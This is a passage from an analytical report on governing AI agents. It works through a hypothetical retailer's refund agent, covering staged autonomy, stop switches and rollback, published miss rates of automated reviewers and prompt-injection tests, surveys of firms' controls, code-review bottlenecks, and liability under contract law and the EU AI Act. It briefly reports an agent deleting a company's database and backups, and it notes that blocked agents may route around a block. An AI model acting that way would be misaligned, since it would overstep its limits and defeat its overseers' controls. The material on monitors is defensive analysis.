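One rule in circulation is that an agent is ready for more freedom when people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. Jarmak traces the figure to a single article by a practitioner, which reports no measurement to support it.

The approval figure is also risky because it depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. Suppose 10% of the agent's refunds are wrong. The agent will pass if tired reviewers catch 30% of the errors, since they will approve 97% of its proposals, but it will fail if attentive reviewers catch 90% and approve only 91%. A firm that uses this threshold will therefore let agents act alone soonest where its reviewers miss the most errors. The retailer can avoid this by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of approved refunds, and by counting any refunds it later has to correct.

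An agent is also less likely to finish a job without error when the job has more steps. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, if errors are independent. The refund agent takes four steps per complaint, so on the same assumptions it would handle about 81% of complaints without error. The retailer should set its threshold for the share of whole complaints handled correctly.

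Small samples can mislead too. An agent with a true error rate of 2% has about a 36% chance of getting 50 refunds in a row right, but only about a 5% chance of getting 150 right. So 150 faultless decisions are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 2%. The retailer can record that many decisions on small refunds in a day, but if it makes three $5,000 refunds a week, it would need about a year to record as many on those. To show that the agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 of these large refunds wrong, it would need around 3,000 faultless decisions, or nearly 20 years. Jarmak concludes that for some actions, a firm's own record can't justify giving an agent more autonomy.

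#### When should the agent go back a stage?

The retailer could check 200 random refunds each week and return the agent to the approval stage if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 2%, this rule would demote the agent needlessly about once every two or three years. If the rate rises to 5%, each weekly check would have a slightly better than even chance of triggering the demotion, so the retailer would wait nearly two weeks on average. That delay may be acceptable for a slow decline, but the retailer needs the spending caps and a stop button for a sudden failure.

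A firm should also return an agent to closer supervision, at least briefly, when it changes the underlying model, because the old record is of a different system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly argues that permissions in general should last only as long as the agent keeps meeting the required standard.

Staged autonomy supports well-placed trust because the firm stops checking only after it has seen results. The extra cost comes early, when the retailer pays for both the agent and the staff who repeat or approve its work. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest "time-to-full-autonomy" as the main measure of progress, read alongside error and reversal rates, but a manager whose bonus depended on the main measure might promote an agent too soon.

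No one has shown that firms that follow these stages make fewer costly mistakes than firms that don't. Larsen and Moghaddam present their design as untested and do not specify exactly how results should change an agent's level. OpenAI says its customers typically do better when they start small, but gives no figures.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A firm has to be able to stop an agent even if the agent ignores a message telling it to stop. Because the refund agent has its own account, an employee can switch off that account's access to the payment program. The retailer needs to decide in advance how much to stop. Freezing every refund because one looks odd would make hundreds of customers wait for no reason, so there should be separate switches for a single payment, a type of refund and the whole agent.

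In some cases, an agent can stop automatically. OpenAI recommends a limit on failed attempts, after which the agent hands the case to a person. If the refund agent has misunderstood the same customer three times, a fourth try is unlikely to help.

The agent should also pause work on a case while an employee considers it. Jarmak warns that the employee may otherwise reject an action after the agent has taken further steps that depend on it. The retailer could lock the case until the employee decides. An approval should expire if the agent changes the request, or the system might pay $90 when the employee approved $60.

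Stopping future payments doesn't recover earlier ones. If the retailer holds refunds overnight, it can easily cancel the day's mistakes. After that, wrong refusals are often easier to correct than wrong payments, because a customer will gladly accept a late refund but may not return a mistaken one.

Backups need the same care as the payment key. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could delete the backups too, and a copy that an agent can reach doesn't protect the firm from that agent. Larsen and Moghaddam would keep the firm's official records separate from the agent's working files. To retreat, a department would return the agent to shadow running, restore the previous version of the agent's working files and go back to its own old tools the same day.

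They also recommend a rollback drill before a firm extends an agent to a second department. The retailer could stop the agent without warning on a quiet morning. The drill would show how long a stop takes and whether anyone on duty knows where the switch is. An agent that makes 1,000 refunds in eight hours makes about two a minute, so a stop that takes ten minutes would let through roughly 20 more.

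The hardest part of stopping an agent may be handling its work afterwards. If staff take ten minutes to settle each complaint by hand, 1,000 complaints a day require about 21 people. A retailer that has kept only three will be very reluctant to stop the agent, even when it should. It could keep more trained staff in other jobs, or accept a backlog and tell customers about it, but either way it pays for the ability to stop the agent even on days when nobody uses it.

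### What can automated review add?

Fixed rules are the best way to check which card gets a refund, because the answer is in the order system. A second AI model may help when an action is wrong only in context. Jarmak recommends exact rules where possible, models for cases that need interpretation, and people for the final verdict, but adds that no independent measurement supports this ordering.

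The most detailed figures come from auto mode, the reviewer in Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic reports that a strict filter on its own blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. The full system, which rechecks whatever the filter flags, blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. The number of harmful actions is an assumption, but it shows what the percentages mean in practice:

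| Reviewer | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions missed | Share of stopped actions that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 846 | 3 | About 5% |
| Full system | 40 | 8 or 9 | About 51% |

The full system misses about five more harmful actions than the strict filter but stops about 806 fewer harmless ones. It is the better choice unless one missed action costs more than about 155 false blocks. If a false block costs $10, the break-even cost of a missed action is about $1,550. A wrong $80 refund costs well under that, but a deleted database could cost far more, so a firm might use the strict filter only for actions that could destroy something valuable.

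The last column matters if people have to review the blocked actions. An employee who checked everything the strict filter stopped would find that about 19 in 20 actions were harmless, and might soon start approving them without reading them.

#### How firm are these figures?

The miss rates come from only 52 harmful actions, so 17% means about nine misses. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be from 9% to 30%, or between 5 and 15 misses in the example. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed aren't in the sample, and an automated reviewer may miss those more often too.

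The rates for harmless actions are based on 10,000 real actions, all from Anthropic's staff. In a separate test of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, the full system missed 5.7%. In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions on tasks they had made deliberately ambiguous. They describe these tasks as a different workload and say the result does not contradict Anthropic's figures.

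Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode with help from Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret until the final test, so the improvement probably didn't come only from tuning auto mode to attacks Anthropic had already seen.

Another test covered hidden instructions, such as a command on a web page to send someone's data elsewhere. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the extra safeguards, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. The result for OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming agent, is more informative about automated review. Attacks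 on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with its automated reviewer on. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

#### Does it reduce harm in real work?

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real work and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode did better at every level of severity. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

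These are shares of the flagged sessions, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose it flagged 380 of 100,000 manual sessions and 1,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. If 24 of the flagged sessions in each group were seriously harmful, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of serious cases per 100,000 sessions of each kind. Those rates could still differ because people who choose auto mode do different work from those who don't.

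Customer reports are also hard to interpret. Since mid-May, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto have included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at the published rate of false blocks, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block. The figure therefore doesn't show how often auto mode stops real harm.

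#### Would it suit the refund agent?

Automated review gives an agent more autonomy than per-action approval does, and gives the firm more control than it would have with no review. It is somewhat less transparent than per-action approval, because people no longer see most of the actions it allows. Wrongly blocking a programming agent usually does little harm, since the agent often finds another way to do the job. A refund agent that tried another way after being blocked might be avoiding the returns policy, so a retailer would do better to send blocked refunds to an employee.

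Anthropic's advice to keep people reviewing high-stakes changes suggests that the retailer should let a model review small refunds and have people review large ones. The published rates all come from other kinds of task, so the retailer can't use them to judge how well this would work. It could instead test the model on old complaints that include known mistakes. Once the model is in use, experienced staff should regularly check a random sample of the refunds it allowed, because checking the blocked ones wouldn't reveal the mistakes it missed.

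## Do controls slow agents down or let firms delegate more?

Surveys of executives support both answers. In one, nearly every firm said its own rules and reviews for AI had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. In another, the few firms with the fullest controls were also the most willing to let agents act alone. Neither survey shows what effect the controls had. Records of programming work are better evidence of how time is spent. AI tools produce code faster than people can review it, and one well-documented company kept up mainly by having people review a smaller share of it.

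### How both could be true

Controls slow agents down when they have to stop and wait for approval. But limits, logs and a stop button can also let a firm leave an agent to work on its own. Das and Teng made a similar argument about business partners, that control can add to a firm's confidence in them.

The two positions are partly about different times. Suppose that checking one of the agent's refunds costs the retailer $1, as before, and settling a complaint by hand costs $5. With 1,000 complaints a day, the retailer spends:

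- $5,000 a day if staff settle everything
- $1,000 if the agent proposes refunds and staff approve each one
- $200 if the payment system enforces limits and staff check only the riskiest 200

If the retailer keeps the agent switched off for 40 days while it builds the limits, it gives up 40 × $4,000 = $160,000 compared with launching immediately under full approval. After that it saves $800 a day, so it needs 200 days to recover that amount. This ignores wrong refunds and the cost of building the limits. A manager surveyed during the 40 days would say that controls had delayed the project, but a year later might say that they had let the agent work alone.

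The retailer would do better to launch with approvals while it builds the limits. Many managers seem to want both speed and control. In Avanade's survey, 87% of managers wanted faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval and control, according to Help Net Security.

### Do firms with better controls delegate more?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey by EY and Oxford Economics, an economic research firm. In July and August 2026, they surveyed 1,754 senior leaders (1,606 executives and 148 government officials) at organisations that used agents and had an annual revenue or budget of at least $250 million. Of these organisations, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them start financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and carry out contracts.

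In the past year, 99% of the organisations had an agent issue or near miss that someone had to deal with. This figure includes wrong actions that the organisation blocked before they had any effect, and the survey didn't measure severity. If the retailer's payment program refused one refund for being $10 over the limit, the retailer could have answered yes.

Only 6% of organisations, or about 105, said they could monitor their agents, detect errors and recover from them across most or all of the agents they used. Single controls were much more common. For example, 65% said they could stop an agent or revoke its access immediately. The 6% differed from the rest in several ways:

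| What organisations reported | Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval | 54% | 33% |
| Trust agents to act on regulatory filings without prior approval | 46% | 24% |
| Stopped every wrong action before it took effect (only those that had one) | 77% | 62% |
| Name time or cost savings among agents' most valuable results | 64% | 39% |

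The first gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With a random sample of 105, the true figure behind the 54% would probably be between 44% and 64%, well above 33%.

However, trusting an agent isn't the same as delegating to it. Across the whole survey, about 34% of leaders trusted agents to act on financial transactions without approval, but only 21% of organisations let agents start such transactions. Some leaders may have been thinking of other work, such as matching invoices to payments. Others were probably describing what they would accept, so their answers are weaker evidence of what their agents do.

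### What else could explain the difference?

EY says that its findings show correlation, not causation. Firms may have delegated first and added controls afterwards. A retailer that lets its agent pay refunds has an urgent reason to build monitoring and a way to cancel payments, while one whose agent only drafts replies doesn't. The survey would find more controls at the first retailer even if they had played no part in its decision to delegate. EY surveyed each organisation only once, so it can't tell whether controls or delegation came first.

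Size could also matter, since a big bank may have both a large risk department and the money to build ambitious agents. But covering "most or all" agents is easier for a firm with three agents than for one with 500, so the 6% could include many firms that use agents very little. A fair comparison would match organisations of similar size that run similar numbers of agents.

The number of agents also affects the figures on wrong actions. Suppose every organisation stops 95% of wrong actions in time. An organisation with five wrong actions in a year has about a 77% chance of stopping them all, while one with nine has about a 63% chance. That difference is nearly as large as the gap EY found, even though the controls are equally good. The real gap could also be larger than the reported one, because an organisation that can't detect mistakes may wrongly believe it stopped them all.

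Finally, some executives may simply describe their organisations favourably whatever the question. Imagine 1,000 executives, of whom 200 tend to do this:

| | Number of executives | Claim full controls | Say they trust agents to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give favourable answers | 200 | 50 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 10 | 28% |

Suppose controls make no difference to trust within each row. Of the 1,000 executives, 60 (6%) claim full controls. Most of them come from the favourable group, so 55% of the 60 say they trust agents to act alone, compared with 33% of the other 940. These invented figures reproduce EY's result almost exactly, even though the controls have no effect.

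Some evidence suggests that executives' survey answers depend on their position. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Veeam in which chief executives were far more confident than heads of security and IT that their company had a complete picture of its AI systems.

Veeam also found that nearly all companies in a small group with good visibility and governance reported measurable results from AI. KPMG, an accounting and consultancy firm, found a similar association in a survey of more than 1,750 leaders. These surveys add less support than their number suggests, because they also compare firms' descriptions of themselves. EY, Veeam and KPMG all sell products or advice that would be more attractive if the causal claim were true. The claim may well be true, but these surveys can't establish it.

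### What do governance reviews delay?

The best-known survey suggesting that controls slow agents down comes from OneTrust, which sells software for managing AI risks. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports that governance, risk or review requirements slowed, paused or complicated agent workflows more often than any other type of AI project. At 96% of organisations, they had affected at least one AI project of any kind. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), the survey took place in June and July 2026 and covered 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million.

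The 96% includes every firm with at least one affected project, so the share of projects affected could be much lower. If each project had a one in three chance of being affected, a firm with eight projects would have a 96% chance of at least one. "Slowed, paused or complicated" could also cover anything from an extra form to a six-month halt. The survey is therefore better evidence that delays are widespread among firms than that they are long.

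The most common reasons for the delays were data quality, access, privacy and security. If a review finds that the refund agent can read every customer's medical complaints, the launch is delayed, but without the review the retailer would launch sooner with the same problem. Respondents also mentioned unclear ownership and manual or inconsistent reviews. A firm could reduce those delays without giving up any control, for example by naming one person to decide and setting a deadline.

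Slow reviews can reduce control, because people go around them. In OneTrust's survey, 33% said employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved ones weren't available quickly enough. Firms sometimes bypass their own controls too. EconoTimes describes a separate EY survey of 202 senior AI executives, in which 98% had formal policies for governing AI and 47% said their organisation had bypassed its process for an urgent deployment.

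The pressure to bypass controls is strong in the technology industry. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 85% of 500 American technology leaders said their organisation put speed to market first and managed risks as the technology developed. They also reported that 52% of AI projects within departments ran without formal approval or oversight. If a firm adds another review to an already slow process, fewer projects might therefore go through it.

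### Where does the delay sit?

Software companies keep detailed records that can show which stage of the work is slow, which surveys can't. A programmer normally submits a finished change as a "pull request", which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

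The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been.

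The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages hide a rise in the total amount of human review. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, the figures imply roughly the following:

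| Kind of human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. But nine times as many changes went through with no human review, and nearly three times as many were approved without comment. To comment on the same share of changes as before, reviewers would have needed to comment on about 121 instead of 65.

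AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They took slightly less time to write, so the delay was mostly in review. They received a few more comments but needed no more rounds of review, which suggests that the delay came from busy reviewers rather than worse code. These comparisons can't rule out that developers used AI for more complicated changes.

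At first the whole process became slower. By the peak in 2025, one in ten completed changes took longer than about 66 hours. The overall figure then improved because the company had started to send more changes through AI review and automatic approval, which avoided the human queue. People were not reviewing faster. Among changes that received a human comment, one in ten still took longer than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

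Human review slowed the work here, and the company recovered the speed by reviewing less. Whether that was a good decision depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that undid earlier ones, and developers who submitted AI-written changes didn't do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing afterwards. These findings are reasonable evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they can't rule out security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

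The company is also an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limiting each developer's use. A firm with a tighter budget might have less code to review and a shorter queue.

### How much speed does automated review add?

Anthropic says auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't explain how it got this figure. The users also chose their own mode, so auto mode may not have caused the difference.

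That choice could explain much of the difference. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than their coworkers before they adopted it. Auto mode's users may also have been more productive to begin with. If they would have submitted 12 pull requests a month without it and everyone else submits 10, auto mode needs to add only half a pull request, or about 4%, to produce a 25% gap.

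It also isn't clear what Anthropic compared auto mode with. Many Claude Code users switch off permission prompts, so the comparison group may include both people who approved every command and people who had no checks to wait for. If so, the 25% figure combines the effect of replacing one control with another and the effect of adding a control where there was none.

Two of Anthropic's customer examples support the case for delegation better than the percentage does. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. Employees can't approve each command while they are asleep, so the commands must be reviewed automatically or not at all. Adobe has agents build and check pricing pages, then hand the finished changes to engineers. People still review the results in both cases, so faster agents will give them more to read.

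### Does more code become more finished software?

A larger study suggests that much of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using records of when they adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

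The full set of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, increased commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, but the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. The gains shrank even more between writing code and releasing software for agents that work alongside the developer, where 741% more lines of code led to only 65% more pull requests (requests to merge code changes) and 20% more releases.

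Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which the slowest stage limits the whole process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all, so 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

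output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of AI-assisted work and H is the amount of human work, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by 26%. But if A rises to 2.8 and H rises to 1.5, output rises by 80%. A firm in this position gains far more from adding reviewers or speeding up each review than from a faster agent.

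However, the result doesn't measure how much controls slow work down. The human work between code and a release includes checking, but also deciding what to build, combining different people's changes and preparing the launch, so a firm that abolished review would still have most of the delays.

Releases may also have become larger. If commits rise to 2.8 times their old number and releases to 1.3 times, each release contains about twice as many commits, so counting releases could understate the gain. App store data make larger releases less likely to be the whole explanation, because Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps in the four marketplaces they studied. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet. The data also leave out software that firms build for their own use, where an agent's work may reach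 its users in fewer steps.

### What study would settle the question?

A firm could introduce controls to its teams in a random order and watch what each team does next. Suppose it has 40 teams whose agents need approval for every action. Each month, it randomly picks a few teams to receive enforced limits, live monitoring and a tested way to stop the agent and undo its work. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison group, and their per-action approvals still protect them.

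The company must let every team decide for itself how many approvals to require, both before and after it receives the controls. If management removed the approvals on the same day, the study couldn't show whether the controls had made anyone more willing to delegate. Three results would be informative:

- **Teams drop approvals and finish more work without more mistakes.** The controls have allowed well-placed delegation.
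- **Teams keep their approvals and the work takes longer.** The controls have only added delay.
- **Teams drop approvals and costly mistakes increase.** The controls have made people trust the agents more than they should.

Randomizing the order of the teams would avoid the main weakness of the study by He and colleagues, in which developers chose when to start using AI. It would also keep model updates from skewing the comparison, since the waiting teams would get a new model in the same month as the other teams.

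The study would have to run for a long time. At He's company, the estimated gain grew from 1.51 times after three months of AI use to 1.99 times after nine, and trust in new controls may build just as slowly. If every team had the controls after four months, there would be no comparison group for effects that appeared later. The company could withhold the controls from ten teams for a full year.

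Teams that share reviewers should receive the controls at the same time. Otherwise, the first teams might submit so much extra work that they slow down reviews for teams that don't have the controls yet, which would make the controls look better than they are. The company should also count finished, correct work, because counting pull requests would reward teams for filling the review queue.

Measuring mistakes takes the most data. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, the company would need experienced staff to re-examine about 2,300 actions taken with the controls and 2,300 taken without them, ideally without knowing which were which. It would need more if mistakes within a team tend to be alike. Disasters such as a deleted database are far too rare to count this way, so the company would have to test the controls with drills and planted errors.

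Anthropic could run a simpler version when it makes auto mode the default for its enterprise customers. If it randomly assigned each customer's switch date, it could compare customers who had switched with those still waiting, and the 25% figure would no longer depend on who chose auto mode. This would compare automated review with whatever those customers use now, so it wouldn't measure the effect of adding monitoring or a stop button.

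The retailer has only one agent, but it could randomly choose which kinds of complaint get enforced limits, such as those about lost parcels, faulty kettles or late deliveries. It would learn less than a company with 40 teams, because the same manager decides how closely to check every kind of complaint. If enforced limits on lost-parcel complaints led the manager to check kettle complaints less closely too, the two kinds would look alike even though the limits had changed how much the manager delegated.

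## Who answers for an agent's actions, and what does the law require?

A firm that deploys an agent will usually be responsible for what the agent does, regardless of who built it or who approved its actions. The firm may recover some of the loss from its supplier, and it can discipline an employee, but neither changes what it owes the customer. The main binding rules are older contract law, the EU's AI Act and a California law on firing that takes effect in July 2027. The most detailed official guidance on agents comes from Singapore and is voluntary.

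### Four parties to one bad refund

Suppose a retailer's refund agent pays $400 for a $40 kettle. The customer had written a long, inventive complaint, and the model accepted it. The latest update from the agent's vendor had broken the price lookup. A manager at the retailer had set the payment limit at $500, and an employee approved the refund along with hundreds of others that day. The model's developer, the vendor, the retailer and the employee could each have done something to prevent the payment.

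It seems reasonable for each of them to answer for what they could have known and changed. That puts most of the responsibility on the retailer, which chose the task, the limit and the number of refunds each employee sees, and little on the employee, who controlled one click. The vendor controls the software around the model, including whether customers get useful logs and limits. The developer controls how the model behaves in general, but may have no contract with the retailer and may not know what it sells.

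IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) divides the work inside a firm along similar lines. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data the agents can access. Product teams test and monitor the agents, security teams look for ways to attack them, and the staff who use them follow the firm's policies and report problems. The regulator is concerned that accountability becomes diffuse when so many people are involved.

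IMDA recommends that contracts with suppliers cover security, performance and data protection. If gaps remain, the firm should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. The retailer should look closely at any cap on the vendor's liability. If the cap is $24,000, a year's fees, and a faulty update causes $50,000 of wrong refunds over two days, the retailer bears $26,000 even if the vendor admits fault.

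The law is less settled on how far a model developer must answer for harm caused by agents that other firms run using its model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may not clarify this much, because OpenAI was running those agents itself, which put it closer to the retailer's position than to a distant supplier's.

An AI agent can't be held partly responsible for its actions, because software has no money to pay damages and loses nothing if someone switches it off. Cheng and colleagues do describe a stage of development in which people and AI "share responsibility" for decisions, and that may be a fair description of how the work gets done.

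### Is it fair to blame the person who approved?

The employee's name is on the $400 refund, so the employee is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the person nearest the machine protects the system and its designers.

Whether the blame is fair depends on whether the employee could have checked the refund. Someone who approves 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, they can check at most 240, and the retailer knew this when it set up the queue. Even a fully staffed team that catches 90% of errors would miss two of the 20 wrong refunds each day, or ten in a working week, so a manager could always find someone to blame.

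Blaming the employee doesn't work well as a safety measure either. If the retailer dismisses the employee, the replacement will face the same queue and probably miss as much, as most people did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Employees who have seen a colleague punished may also keep quiet about mistakes they find later. And a manager who can blame the approver has less reason to lower the $500 limit, even though a lower limit would have stopped this payment without anyone having to notice it.

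Approvers can still deserve blame. Suppose an employee reviews three large refunds a day, has the complaint and the order on the screen, and can refuse without getting into trouble. If that employee approves a $5,000 refund without opening the complaint, the failure is mostly theirs. Before holding a reviewer responsible for an approval, the retailer should be able to show that the reviewer had the time, information, skill and authority to refuse.

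### Contracts and promises made by software

American law dealt with software that makes contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if nobody on either side knew about the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which also applies in New York.

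A retailer therefore can't escape a purchase just by showing that no employee approved it. In their commentary, the drafters treat the program as a tool and hold its user generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

UETA removes one objection to a contract, but other contract law still decides whether a contract exists and on what terms. If a retailer normally buys 60 kettles at a time and its agent orders 6,000, the supplier may have had good reason to suspect a mistake, and a court might release the retailer from the order. Under UETA, an individual customer who makes an error while dealing with a firm's program can sometimes undo the transaction if the program gave them no chance to correct it, but a firm can't use that rule when its own agent made the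 error.

A firm can also be liable for what its agent says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

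The decision is famous, but it came from a small-claims tribunal, and courts don't have to follow it, even in British Columbia. It also concerned a chatbot's wrong statement rather than an agent's action, though a refund agent that emails a customer to promise $40 is doing something very similar. Under the CMA's guidance in Britain, firms are likewise responsible for what their agents do.

Under the tribunal's reasoning, a retailer that had tested its agent and regularly checked its replies could argue that it took reasonable care. That might defeat a negligence claim, though the customer could still argue that the email was a binding promise.

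### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act is binding law, but its most demanding duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration or access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

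An agent that issues refunds for kettles almost certainly isn't high-risk, but one the retailer used to sort job applications, or to rate its refund reviewers and recommend which to keep, probably would be.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

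Article 14 concerns the "provider", the company that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias"
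- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Article 26 sets duties for the "deployer", the firm that uses the system. The firm must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if the system seems dangerous. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, so deleting an agent's log after 30 days would break the law. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work.

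Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. A retailer that bought a general office agent and set it to reject job applicants might therefore take on the provider's duties as well as its own, and couldn't simply refer a regulator to the vendor.

Article 50, on disclosure, covers far more agents because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the article's duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. If the retailer built its own refund agent for European customers, it is the provider, and signing the emails "Sophie" without explaining that she is an AI would probably break the rule. The law therefore requires this disclosure even when it may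 lose the firm some goodwill, whereas research on trust leaves the choice to the firm.

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before August. The European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

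A large firm that breaks these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Would per-action approval satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 requires oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

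Approval probably isn't enough on its own either. It lets people reject an output but doesn't help them understand the system's limits, and a long queue may worsen the over-reliance that the article names as a risk. Suppose the retailer's hiring agent recommends rejecting 2,700 of 3,000 applicants for Christmas jobs. A recruiter who spends 15 seconds on each rejection will finish in about 11 hours, while reading those applications properly, at three minutes each, would take 135 hours. The faster recruiter would have approved every rejection, but it is hard to call that oversight effective.

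A provider could reply that Article 14 is about design. The article requires that people can remain aware of automation bias, but it does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider that warns recruiters about over-reliance, explains the system's weaknesses and supplies a stop button might say that it has met its obligations, and that the retailer is responsible for the rushed recruiter under Article 26.

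That defence has some merit, because a vendor can't control how many recruiters its customer employs. It is weaker if the vendor designed a screen that shows only a name, the word "reject" and a button. Courts haven't ruled on it, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027. In the meantime, a deployer would be much better placed if it could show how many planted errors its recruiters catch, how long they spend on each file and how often they overrule the agent.

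Replacing approval with spot checks wouldn't be safe for job applicants. The EU's data protection law separately restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and it could cover a rejection that no person considered. It might be better to have the hiring agent rank the applications and let recruiters who have time to read them decide which to reject.

### California's rule on firing

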